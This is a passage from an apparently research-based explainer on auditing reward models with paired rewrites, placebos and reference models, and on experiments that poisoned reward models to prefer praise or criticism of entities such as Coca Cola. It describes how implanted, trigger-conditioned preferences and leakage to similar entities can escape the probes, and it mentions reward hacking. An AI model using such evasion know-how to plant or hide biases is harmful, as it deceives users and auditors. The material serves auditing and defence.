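The second rewrite costs little. Reber and colleagues paid about 60 dollars to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o, or roughly an eighth of a cent per rewrite.

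### How much length bias remains?

Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias comes from naive comparisons. In one example, someone had asked why shaking our arms and legs after stretching makes them feel better. A short answer scored 0.113, and GPT-4o's longer version, which explained the same reflex with some repetition, scored 0.127. When GPT-4o shortened that version again, the new short answer scored 0.138. The estimated effect of extra length was +0.013 with the single rewrite, which compares the longer version with the original, but −0.011 with the double rewrite, which compares it with the new short answer. GPT-4o's wording, rather than the extra length, seems to have raised the score.

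One answer is weak evidence, but average results on several leading reward models also suggest that imperfect rewrites distort the estimates. The naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates, while those for sentiment were smaller, so the naive method can err in either direction. The correction also changed a comparison between FsfairX and a reward model that the company NCSOFT designed to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including its apparent preference for longer answers. According to the double-rewrite estimates, NCSOFT's model improved less on length than the naive estimates suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

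*Reward Bias Substitution*, by contrast, treats length as a real and important route to reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores without giving better answers. It notes that the responses annotators prefer in preference datasets are disproportionately long, so a reward model can learn length as a stand-in for quality. It also cites work in which weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

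These findings are compatible with Reber and colleagues' results. A long answer often contains more useful material, and a reward model that favours it for that reason will show a correlation with length without rewarding length itself. The failures after the correlation was weakened suggest that some of the correlation reflected what people wanted. The double rewrite doesn't settle the matter either, because GPT-4o was told only to make an answer longer or shorter, and the instruction didn't specify whether to do this with padding or with new information. For an auditor, a correlation between length and reward is poor evidence of tampering, and a large one can shrink a great deal when matched texts are compared.

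### When the second rewrite can't restore the response

The double rewrite works for typos because the second rewrite doesn't need to restore them, but it fails if the first rewrite deletes content that the second one needs. In one of Reber and colleagues' helpfulness samples, the original response summarized treatment options for anxiety, and the unhelpful version was "There are pills and talking." When GPT-4o was asked to make this helpful again, it offered to assist and asked for more details. The original scored 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047 and the second rewrite 0.040. The single-rewrite difference of +0.117 is much closer to the truth here than the double-rewrite difference of −0.007, which would mean that the reward model slightly penalizes helpfulness.

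*VoirDire* (2026) uses rewritten pairs to make language models more reliable judges of text. It treats accidental changes to the content being judged separately from other side changes, a distinction that is also useful for reward models. The effect of a corrected typo is a nuisance that may cancel out. Losing a list of treatments, however, changes the quality of the response and should change a good reward model's score. Removing a product recommendation can also change the quality if the reasons for it disappear too, because the rewriter then has to invent new ones.

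Some responses don't have the feature in any meaningful sense. GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, and its final version asked whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples and kept only datasets where the feature was consistently well defined. A probe of sentiment towards a company should therefore start from responses that already express an opinion about it.

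### Implanted preferences can break both assumptions

Reber and colleagues developed the method for ordinary reward models. The additivity assumption needs more care when a preference has been implanted, because the attacker can choose when that preference takes effect.

Suppose someone has trained a reward model to add 2.0 points for praise of Coca-Cola, but only in responses written entirely in lower case. Otherwise the model ignores sentiment and gives 0.5 points for proper capital letters. The auditor starts from a lower-case response that praises the drink, and the rewriter tidies up the capitals, as language models tend to do:

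| Version | Praises Coca-Cola | Capital letters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | no | 3.0 |
| Rewrite | no | yes | 1.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | yes | 1.5 |

The same lower-case response without the praise would score 1.0, so the true effect is 2.0. The single rewrite gives 1.5 and the double rewrite gives 0. Double rewriting removed the spurious effect of typos, but here it hides the implanted preference because the rewriter erased the condition that triggers it. A nonsense trigger such as "velmora quint" could be lost in the same way, since a rewriter may well delete it as a mistake.

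A condition breaks additivity when it depends on something the rewriter changes, such as spelling, capitals, formatting or tone. The term f(w, z) can still combine the feature with the topic in any way, and it can also depend on the prompt. If the preference for Coca-Cola applies only in answers about food, the double rewrite is still unbiased, because the rewriter doesn't change the topic. However, a bonus of 2.0 that applies to 5% of the prompts raises the average by only 0.1, which is easy to miss, so the auditor should also calculate the difference separately for each topic.

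In the lower-case example, the original scored 1.5 points more than a tidier text with the same sentiment, whereas tidying the typos raised the score. Someone therefore has to read the responses that lose a lot of reward after two rewrites. The loss alone isn't enough to go on, since the anxiety summary lost even more for a reason unrelated to any implanted preference.

The first assumption fails if adding the feature has different side effects from removing it. Let a be the average off-target part of the score after the rewriter adds the brand, and b the average after it removes the brand. Then the double-rewrite difference is on average

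[f(1, z) − f(0, z)] + (a − b)

Adding a brand might make the text sound a little like an advertisement and lower its reward by 0.1 points, while removing it might leave an awkward sentence and lower the reward by 0.4. Then a − b is +0.3, and the reward model appears to favor the brand by 0.3 points more than it does. This error has the same sign whether or not the original had the brand, so balancing the sample doesn't remove it.

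An asymmetry of this kind is likely. He and colleagues found that both of their grading models rated plain removals below additions. They also tested whether behaviours that seemed to explain FsfairX's scores actually affected them. With their best explanations, adding the behaviour raised the score in 65% of cases, removing it lowered the score in 59%, and both happened in only 48%. Some of this mismatch comes from the test's design, because they added the behaviour to the worse of two responses and removed it from the better one. But faulty rewriting can explain some of the most lopsided results. One prompt asked how many legs a MacBook has. Adding a description of the laptop's physical structure to an incorrect answer (four legs) raised the score by 5.73, while removing the description from a correct answer lowered it by only 0.69. It is hard to add that description without also correcting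 the mistake about the legs.

A placebo edit is the best available correction. The auditor puts Pepsi through the same two rewrites and subtracts its result from Coca-Cola's. If the side effects are about equal for both brands, a − b cancels. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction to study question answering. One edit replaces the correct answer in a passage with a marker, and the placebo replaces other words with the same marker, so any effect of the marker itself cancels.

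The placebo should change about as much text as the real edit, which is difficult for large rewrites. *Compared to What?* (2026) tried to match paraphrases in size to edits of medical case descriptions. When changing the patient's gender altered one token out of 58, the paraphrasing model matched that size on the first attempt. A rewrite in a colourful style changed 222 tokens, and after 50 attempts the closest acceptable paraphrase changed 142.

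### When a mechanical edit is better

A mechanical edit is better than any rewrite whenever a program can add, remove or swap the feature without damaging the sentence. Typos, capitals and tone are then identical in both versions, so there is no off-target term to cancel and neither assumption is needed. The edit also preserves any unusual property of the original that an implanted preference might depend on. In the lower-case example, replacing "refreshing" with "sickly" in the original text would have shown the full 2.0 points. Fixed strings, names and complete sentences can all be edited this way, though inserting them still requires placebos.

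*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of edit. In its mathematics data, the feature is a sentence giving an opinion, which can be deleted or replaced exactly. Changing a person's gender throughout a text is harder, so a language model does the editing and may mark an edit as impossible. Claude Sonnet then judges each rewrite, and five automatic checks follow. One check requires the new text to have between 0.75 and 1.30 times as many words as the original, so a rewrite that passes could still be 30% longer.

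Mechanical edits are a narrower test, however. Swapping "refreshing" for "sickly" measures only the reaction to two words, and a reward model with an implanted liking for praise of Coca-Cola might respond more strongly to a warm paragraph. Using several dozen word pairs helps. Alternatively, a language model can write one favourable and one unfavourable sentence about the company, and a program can insert each at the same place in copies of the same response. The two sentences may still differ in length or style, but the rest of the response stays the same.

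## How much do ordinary reward models react to such edits?

An auditor who has clean pairs still needs to know how untampered reward models react to the same edits. Published measurements show that they can react very strongly. Some of their win rates are close to 100% and others close to zero, although nobody has reported tampering with any of the models. (That is the most one can say about a public reward model, because developers often pool preference data from many sources.)

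### People as the standard

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on five features that language models tend to overuse: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). They collected 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

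GPT-4o answered each question, and both versions in the pair came from a double rewrite of its answer. Three people judged each pair. The human win rate is the share of pairs in which the majority chose the version with the feature.

| Feature | Win rate, average of four reward models | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
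| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | somewhat below the human rate | about 50% |

The human win rates suggest that the reward models have a serious bias towards jargon and none towards structure. People chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, so the reward models' win rate of 47.5% is 26.6 percentage points too high. People also chose the structured version about nine times in ten, so the reward models predicted their taste well. Using 50% as the baseline for every edit would lead to the opposite conclusion, because the reward models chose the structured version far more than half the time and the version with jargon about half the time.

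The human win rate is the fair standard for a harmless feature because a reward model is meant to predict what people prefer. A reward model with a win rate of 50% for structure would have been a worse predictor on these questions. But the standard doesn't suit every feature. If the feature is an invented statistic, annotators who don't notice the invention may like it, and a reward model that matched them would also favor it. If the feature is a nonsense string such as "velmora quint", people would choose the plain version almost every time. A win rate of 50% would be far above the human rate, but it could mean only that nonsense doesn't affect the reward model's scores. Tests with placebo strings would show whether that is the case.

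Even for a harmless feature, a good reward model's win rate can be further from 50% than the human one, on the same side. Suppose that, for every answer, 60% of people prefer the list version. A reward model that had learned this perfectly would give each list a lead of 0.41, since sigmoid(0.41) is about 0.6. Every difference would be positive, so its win rate would be 100%, while the majority of three randomly chosen annotators would prefer the list in only 65% of pairs. This effect can't explain the result for length, where the two rates are on opposite sides of 50%, or for jargon, where the reward models' rate is closer to 50%. If the scores are well calibrated, the auditor can avoid the problem by converting each reward difference into a probability and averaging the probabilities.

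### Disagreement on individual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a reward model and the human majority favored different versions of the same pair. They disagreed in 39.4% of cases on average, ranging from about 13% for structure to more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. For sycophancy, reward models and people favored the flattering version about equally often, but their choices differed in 40.6% of pairs. Two judges who each independently picked the flattering version half the time would disagree in 50%.

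Some of this disagreement comes from the annotators. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The score for length was 71.9%, which means only about 16% of the votes were unanimous. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, although the comparison is inexact because the annotators could also declare a tie. Ties and three-way splits also left only 89 usable pairs for length, so the human win rate of 33.7% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. That uncertainty could explain a gap of 5 points, but not the 26-point gap for length.

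The 89.5% figure for structure is slightly uncertain because the published instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the figure measures something other than a preference for lists.

A further analysis measured how well the difference in the feature predicted which version won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was about three times as strong for the reward models' choices (+0.36) as for people's (−0.12), and in the opposite direction.

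Collecting human judgements is expensive, and two common-sense substitutes are unreliable. One is to use annotators' choices in the training data. In a sample of pairs from that data where only one response contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the matched pairs. A likely reason is that jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expertise, whereas in a matched pair it is added without any. The other substitute is to use a language model as a judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

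### Length, hedging and agreement in five reward models

Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers so they could measure whether a feature can outweigh correctness. Three of the five reward models they tested belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. These share a training pipeline but start from different language models, two from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI and also starts from a Llama model. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

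| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is longer | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | +34.2 points | −9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 points | −30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 points | −23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 points | −27.1 points | 30.8% |
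| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −25.0 points | −22.6 points | 58.3% |

The length test used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a longer version of the correct answer of about 477 words. AllenAI's model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in 81.2% of cases when the correct answer was short, but in only 56.2% when it was long. The DeBERTa model did so in 49.5% of cases with the short answers, no better than chance, and in 83.7% with the long ones, so it was mostly rewarding length. An auditor who didn't know how these models ordinarily react to length might suspect that someone had trained the DeBERTa model to reward long answers and AllenAI's to penalize them. The long versions came from a single rewrite, and the instructions for it also asked for more explanation, so the figures may partly reflect changes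 other than length.

Results from the five models also show how misleading comparisons of unmatched responses can be. On the mixed questions of the benchmark RewardBench 2, the scores of AllenAI's model correlated with length at +0.37, even though it penalised longer answers to the mathematics problems. When Fein and colleagues instead compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. The prompts also differed, but the drop fits the earlier finding that naive comparisons exaggerate length bias.

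For hedging, a template changed "The answer is…" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", with no off-target changes. A sensible reward model should prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer because it is less misleading. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models did so in only 0.7% to 5.6% of pairs, though none had any known tampering. An auditor testing for a preference for direct wording would therefore see win rates above 94%.

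In the last test, the user's message suggested an answer. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so an agreement rate above zero in the last column shows that adding the wrong suggestion changed some rankings. When the suggestion was correct, the smallest Skywork model ranked the correct answer first only 84.0% of the time, down from 100% without a suggestion. Adding any suggestion seems to upset some rankings, which may account for part of the 43.1%. The same could happen in a test for a trigger in the prompt, which is another reason to include placebo strings.

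These results are consistent with the finding that reward models favor flattery no more than people do. Flattering wording and agreement with a false answer are both called sycophancy, but they are different features with different baselines.

### Answer order and writing style

The order of a question's answer options also affects reward models, though it shouldn't. Fein and colleagues put the correct answer to multiple-choice questions in each of the positions A to D. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 7.6 to 17.2 points for the four newer models. On MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, it was only 0.8 to 5.3 points. When the options were listed in running text instead, the DeBERTa model favoured the last option and the others favoured the first.

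They also tested whether reward models prefer the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, and compared this with the response's reward. The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Correlations of that size could mean that style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses. The test compared unrelated responses, so other properties of the texts may partly explain the correlations. Even so, the result is another reason not to compare a person's text with a language model's rewrite.

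### Changes that preserve the meaning

Some edits shouldn't affect a judgement of quality. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to the examples of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. These included paraphrasing the texts, introducing typos, putting spaces around punctuation marks, adding a random Twitter handle, and appending "and true is true" five times. Both responses were usually changed in the same way. Making both slightly uglier may lower both scores, but it shouldn't change which one is better.

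Wu and colleagues tested seven ordinary scoring models and three models that choose between two responses on examples altered in 28 ways. All ten lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. The scoring model that was most accurate on the original examples lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. In the original mathematics examples, the correct solution always put its final answer in a box and the wrong one always put it under a heading. When the two formats were swapped, one model's accuracy fell from more than 95% to 73%. It had apparently learned to reward the box as well as the correct answer.

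Some of these changes are unnatural. One adds the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. Paraphrasing is milder. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained, it lowered accuracy on ordinary conversations by 5.0 points, while the other changes lowered it by 15.9 points on average.

Rankings also understate how much the scores move. Some changes had little effect on accuracy but altered the scores drastically. For example, if typos lower the scores of both responses by 2 points, the ranking stays the same, but a paired probe edits only one of the two texts, so it would show the full difference of −2. An auditor therefore can't assume that a reward model with stable rankings has small reward differences.

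### Measuring the size of the reaction

Liu and colleagues developed a measure of sensitivity for use during training. In a preference pair, an edit removes a surface property from the chosen response, such as bold type or a confident tone, and leaves the rejected response alone. Let m be the chosen response's lead before the edit and m′ its lead afterwards. The sensitivity is

average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits for which m′ < 0)

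where the average and the share cover all valid edits of that response, and μ sets the weight of the second term. The rejected response's score cancels out of m − m′, so the first term is the ordinary reward difference without its sign.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.6, its edited version 1.8 and the rejected response 2.0. The lead falls from 0.6 to −0.2, so the edit moves the score by 0.8 and reverses the ranking. If the rejected response had scored 1.0, the score would still have moved by 0.8, but the ranking would have stayed the same. The second term thus adds information that the reward difference lacks, namely whether the reaction is large enough to change a choice. (It also counts pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly before the edit, so it slightly overstates the number of reversals.)

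The average size of the reward differences, ignoring their sign, shows how unsteady a reward model is in general, but not whether it favours a feature. If an edit raises half the scores by 0.8 and lowers the other half by 0.8, the mean difference is zero but the average size is 0.8. Any unsteadiness makes the average size greater than zero. Liu and colleagues found that surface edits to length, formatting, wordiness and tone moved an ordinarily trained reward model's scores a good deal and reversed some rankings.

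### The baseline depends on the prompts

The Llama-based Skywork reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not on a broad mixture of prompts. Of the seven formatting features that Wang and colleagues tested on it, it favoured only bold type on the broad mixture. Its preference for lists in how-to guides is reasonable, since lists suit a sequence of steps better than they suit most other answers. But an auditor who took the baseline from the broad mixture and then tested the suspect model on how-to questions would find a preference for lists that seemed unexplained.

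The reaction to hedging varied even more. When the answers were wrong, AllenAI's model scored the hedged version higher in 5.6% of pairs on school mathematics and in 62.6% on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. The same reward model therefore appears to penalize the same hedging sentence strongly on one set of questions and favor it mildly on the other.

More strangely, the same model rewarded redundant whitespace. On questions about politics, Wang and colleagues found that triple spaces between words raised the score by 0.41 on average in one batch, although a language model acting as judge almost never preferred them. The reward model showed the same preference on most, but not all, conversational topics where the user wanted plain text. An auditor would expect an implanted trigger to work this way, with a meaningless property of the text raising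 the score only on certain topics. But this is a leading public model, and there is no sign that anyone implanted the preference.

The wording of the edit matters as well. On everyday questions, the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly favoured "more structured" answers, while the Skywork model had no preference for lists on the broad mixture. The reward models and prompts differed, but so did the rewriting instructions. A request for more structure may also produce headings and bold type, whereas Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to leave all other formatting alone. Published win rates are therefore a useful warning, but they can't replace scoring a reference model on the auditor's own pairs.

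### Choosing a reference model

A reference model should show how the suspect model would have reacted if no one had tampered with it. The two models may use different scales, which can vary widely even within one series. On RewardBench 2, the better response's average lead over the others was 3.65 points for one Skywork-V2 model and 20.22 for another. Comparing the two models therefore requires dividing each one's score differences by the spread of its own scores.

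The comparison works best together with a placebo. Suppose the suspect model scores Coca-Cola 1.4 points above Pepsi and has a spread of 2, which makes 0.7 standard deviations. A reference model scores Coca-Cola 0.1 points higher and has a spread of 0.5, which makes 0.2. The preference for Coca-Cola that the reference model doesn't share is then

1.4 / 2 − 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.5

The placebo removes the reaction to soft-drink brands in general, and the reference removes any natural advantage Coca-Cola has over Pepsi. How much we can trust the 0.5 depends on what else differs between the two models.

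The closest reference is the same base model, trained in the same way but without the suspect data. Usually only the developer can make one, and someone has to know which data to leave out. If the developer removes every preference pair that mentions Coca-Cola, the genuine comparisons are lost along with the poisoned ones, and the reference never learns what people think of soft drinks. Even a small amount of data can matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues lowered the win rate for jargon by 25.8 points with 750 edited pairs and 250 ordinary ones, while average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. They designed those pairs to discourage jargon, so the accidental effects of leaving data out should be smaller, but it would be wise to replace the suspect data with trusted comparisons on the same subjects. Training several references with different random seeds would show how much the result varies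 by chance.

Other public reward models are easier to obtain, but they may differ from the suspect model in almost everything. The table of five reward models allows two useful comparisons. The Llama-based Skywork and AllenAI models share a base model but were trained differently, and their rates of agreement with a wrong suggestion are 30.8% and 58.3%. The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters share a training pipeline but have different base models, and their rates are 23.7% and 30.8%. The effect of longer answers also differs more in the first comparison than in the second, while the effect of hedging differs by about 4 points in both. Two comparisons are weak evidence, but they suggest that an auditor should look for a reference model with similar training data before looking for one with the same base model.

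A reference model trained on data similar to the suspect's may have learned from the same poisoned examples. All four reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues were trained on one collection, which pools several preference datasets and is used to train many of the best open reward models. If someone had poisoned one of those datasets, all four models could have acquired the implanted preference. Comparing them with one another would then show almost no difference, which would make the preference look natural. It is safer to use at least two references, one trained on similar data and one whose documented sources don't overlap with the suspect's. If the suspect differs only from the second, the shared data are worth checking.

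An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the suspect model saved partway through training, has the same base model and developer, but natural sensitivity also develops during training. Liu and colleagues used their sensitivity measure to decide which training pairs should count for less. When they calculated it only once, before training, the finished reward model was 66.4% accurate on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Calculating it once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and updating it throughout gave 73.1%. The two early measurements led to lower accuracy than ordinary training because the reward model had not yet acquired its final sensitivities. A preference that is missing from an early checkpoint but present in the final model could therefore be natural rather than implanted.

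A late checkpoint has the opposite problem, because if the poisoned pairs are spread evenly through the data, a copy saved after 80% of training has already been trained on about 80% of them. Checkpoints are most useful when the suspect data arrived all at once, for example when a developer bought a new batch of preference pairs and continued training on it. The auditor can then score the same pairs on copies saved before and after that training, and use placebo edits to measure how much the unpoisoned part of the batch changed the model's reactions.

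## What do paired probes show on deliberately poisoned reward models?

Researchers who poison a reward model themselves know which preference they implanted. They can also train an ideal reference model, using the same base model and data apart from the poisoned pairs. Several groups have done this since 2023. They mostly wanted to test how well attacks work, so few of their comparisons are as closely matched as those in a good probe. Their results still show how strongly an implanted preference can affect a reward model's choices, and where a probe might miss it.

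### Entities and sentiment

In one of the early experiments, Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to train reward models to prefer either praise or criticism of one of six entities (Coca Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Antifa). They poisoned two preference datasets, HH-RLHF (about 44,000 pairs of machine-written replies) and SHP (about 349,000 pairs of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes). This gave 24 poisoned reward models, all based on a language model with 3 billion parameters. The poisoned pairs made up about 5% of HH-RLHF and 1% of SHP.

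The test used new prompts, each with four kinds of reply. The original better and worse replies came from the dataset. Google's language model PaLM 2 wrote the other two, starting from the original better reply. The target reply mentions the entity with the sentiment the attacker wanted, and the opposite reply mentions it with the other sentiment. The table shows how often the first reply in each comparison scored higher than the second. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for attacks that favour praise and the second for those that favour criticism.

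| Comparison | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original better over original worse | 71.8% | 71.8% / 71.9% | 72.6% | 72.8% / 72.6% |
| Target over original worse | 63.0% / 52.5% | 96.7% / 86.2% | 79.2% / 80.6% | 95.6% / 93.8% |
| Target over original better | 30.5% / 13.9% | 95.2% / 80.4% | 62.1% / 67.4% | 91.2% / 88.5% |
| Target over opposite | 64.4% / 35.0% | 95.5% / 88.2% | 46.5% / 52.2% | 91.4% / 92.1% |
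| Original worse over opposite | 47.6% / 37.0% | 67.9% / 54.3% | 19.4% / 20.8% | 37.4% / 70.4% |
| Original better over opposite | 86.1% / 69.5% | 82.0% / 75.4% | 32.6% / 37.9% | 60.8% / 81.1% |

Comparing the target reply with the original better reply comes closest to probing for mentions of an entity. In training, both kinds of reply had appeared as the better one in their pairs, but the two were never paired with each other, so the result shows which preference is stronger. On HH-RLHF, poisoning raised the target reply's win rate by about 65 percentage points. On SHP, the increase was 29 points for praise and 21 for criticism. Accuracy on the original pairs stayed near 72%.

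The increase is smaller on SHP because the clean model already preferred the target replies to the original better ones about 67% of the time. The same win rate would be alarming on HH-RLHF, where the clean model chose criticism of an entity only 13.9% of the time.

Comparing praise with criticism tests whether the reward model's score depends on how a reply portrays the entity. The clean HH-RLHF model preferred praise in 64.4% of pairs, and the clean SHP model had almost no preference. After poisoning, the average preference for the sentiment the attacker wanted was between 88% and 96% in all four cases. On SHP, this comparison separated poisoned from clean models better than the comparison with the original reply, with increases of 45 and 40 points. A likely reason is that the same language model wrote both texts from the same original, so they differ less in other ways.

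Comparisons with the original replies also show how poisoning affects mentions in the wrong sentiment. On SHP, the clean model chose the opposite reply over the original better reply in 67.4% of pairs when the attacker wanted praise and in 62.1% when the attacker wanted criticism. Poisoning reduced these figures to 39.2% and 18.9% on average, so the reward models had learned to penalise the wrong sentiment as well as to reward the right one. There were exceptions, such as the SHP model with an implanted preference for praise of Coca Cola, which still chose criticism of it over the original better reply 77.2% of the time.

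Testing only sentiment can miss a preference for mentions. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained further reward models without showing them any opposite replies. On HH-RLHF, these models chose the target reply over the original better one in more than 99% of pairs, an even stronger preference than before. When the attacker wanted praise, they chose praise over criticism in only 77.5% of pairs, compared with 64.4% for the clean model. When the attacker wanted criticism, they chose criticism over praise in 45.5%, compared with 35.0%. They had learned to reward almost any mention of the entity, so comparing only favourable with unfavourable mentions would have shown a modest shift, far smaller than a test of mentions would have found.

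### How well matched were the replies?

PaLM 2 wrote these as new replies similar to the originals, not as minimal edits. The selection limited their length but did not keep the rest of the text fixed. Some pairs nearly match, such as one about preventing wrinkles, where the favourable version repeats the original almost word for word and adds a remark about Coca Cola preventing thirst. Other pairs have little in common. One original reply is a long personal story about using ants to get rid of bed bugs, and its unfavourable version is a short paragraph that compares bed bugs to Coca Cola and recommends Pepsi as a remedy.

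Many of the new replies are also worse answers. When a user asked for a major battle of the American Civil War, the favourable version named the Pfizer vaccine. A clean reward model should score this reply low regardless of any preference about Pfizer. Such replies probably explain much of the clean HH-RLHF model's low win rate. They also mean that the poisoned model's preference had to outweigh a real loss of quality. With matched pairs, where the brand name makes sense in the sentence, the clean model's win rate would be closer to 50%.

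On SHP the side effects seem to run in the opposite direction, since the clean model favoured the target replies. The originals are comments by Reddit users, and the target replies are a language model's rewrites of them. A preference for the language model's style could explain the result, although the experiment didn't test this. This would be the same problem as with a single rewrite, where the rewriter's polish counts towards the reward difference.

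Target replies also differ from the original better replies in length, but comparing them with opposite replies suggests that the poisoned models had not merely learned to prefer longer text. On HH-RLHF, a rule that always picks the longer text would choose the target reply over the opposite reply in 53.8% of pairs for praise and 41.0% for criticism, while the poisoned models chose it in 95.5% and 88.2%. The comparison with the original better replies is less clear for criticism, where the poisoned models chose the target reply in 80.4% of pairs, only slightly more than the length rule's 75.0%. For praise, the length rule would choose it in 78.5%.

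Comparing each poisoned model with a clean one on the same texts removes much of this difficulty, because quality, style and length are the same for both. The change from 13.9% to 80.4% must come from training. It may not be entirely a reaction to the entity, since the reward model could have learned to reward any feature shared by the target replies in its training data.

### Swapping the entity for a similar one

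To find out how much of the preference was specific to the entity, Baumgärtner and colleagues used a placebo edit that replaced each name in the target replies with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola or BP for Shell. They then compared the edited replies with the original better ones.

| Poisoned reward models | Win rate with the target entity | Win rate with the similar entity |
|---|---|---|
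| HH-RLHF, praise | 95.2% | 76.2% |
| HH-RLHF, criticism | 80.4% | 51.3% |
| SHP, praise | 91.2% | 74.9% |
| SHP, criticism | 88.5% | 75.9% |

The win rate fell in all four cases, which shows that the name itself affected the reward models' scores. But it stayed far above the clean HH-RLHF model's win rates of 30.5% and 13.9% for the unswapped replies. If the clean model would have scored replies naming Pepsi about the same as those naming Coca Cola, most of the increase on HH-RLHF also applied to untargeted entities. The reward models may have generalised from one company to its competitors, or learned to favour the way PaLM 2 mentions a company in a reply.

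This is a problem for auditors who subtract the placebo result, because they also subtract any part of the implanted preference that has spread to the similar entity. In the SHP model with an implanted liking for criticism of Coca Cola, the win rate was 87.1% for Coca Cola and 86.9% for Pepsi. An auditor looking only at the 0.2-point difference would have seen no sign of the preference. The swap may also have damaged some texts, such as the one that already recommended Pepsi against bed bugs. Replacing "refugees" with "migrants" lowered the win rate for praise on HH-RLHF by only 4 points, from 95.4% to 91.4%, whereas replacing Antifa with FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement, lowered it by 38 points.

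A reference model avoids this, because an untampered model wouldn't share the preference for either name. Comparing the Coca Cola and Pepsi versions directly would also help, because two texts can each beat a third in 87% of cases even if one of them always scores a little higher than the other.

### From the reward model to the policy

Baumgärtner and colleagues then used the poisoned reward models to train policies through three rounds of best-of-N. They counted an attack as successful if the share of top-ranked replies mentioning the entity in the desired sentiment kept growing and reached at least 10%. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In all six attacks meant to produce praise on HH-RLHF, the policy ended up praising the entity in at least 99.5% of its top-ranked replies, often on unrelated subjects.

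Success generally required the reward model to choose the target reply over the original better reply in at least 82.8% of pairs. The one exception was the attack for criticism of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF, where the reward model's win rate was 71.4% and the final share was 11.2%. A high win rate was no guarantee, however, as the six failed attacks show:

| Failed attack | Reward model's win rate | Desired mentions before best-of-N | Desired mentions after three rounds |
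|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, criticism (HH-RLHF) | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Refugees, criticism (HH-RLHF) | 72.7% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Coca Cola, praise (SHP) | 94.0% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| Coca Cola, criticism (SHP) | 87.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Planned Parenthood, criticism (SHP) | 80.4% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Shell, criticism (SHP) | 91.6% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

Three of these reward models had win rates well above 82.8%. In all the failed attacks, the policy rarely produced the desired mention to begin with. Best-of-N can only select from replies the policy writes, so a reward model's preference has no effect if the preferred content never appears among the samples. Every attack succeeded where the policy started with more than 5.3% desired mentions, but some also succeeded from a much lower level. For example, criticism of Antifa on HH-RLHF rose from 1.9% to 55.7%.

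The 82.8% figure therefore describes 24 attacks on one type of reward model, and using it as a general limit for safety would be a mistake. It also depends on the imperfectly matched pairs, since the same reward models would have had different win rates on pairs made with minimal edits.

The policies had also learned from some of the poisoned replies before best-of-N began, so the reward model wasn't the only possible cause of the entity mentions. To separate the two effects, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among samples from the poisoned policies. It rarely selected replies with entity mentions until they made up a majority of the samples. The increase from a few mentions to many therefore came from the poisoned reward model.

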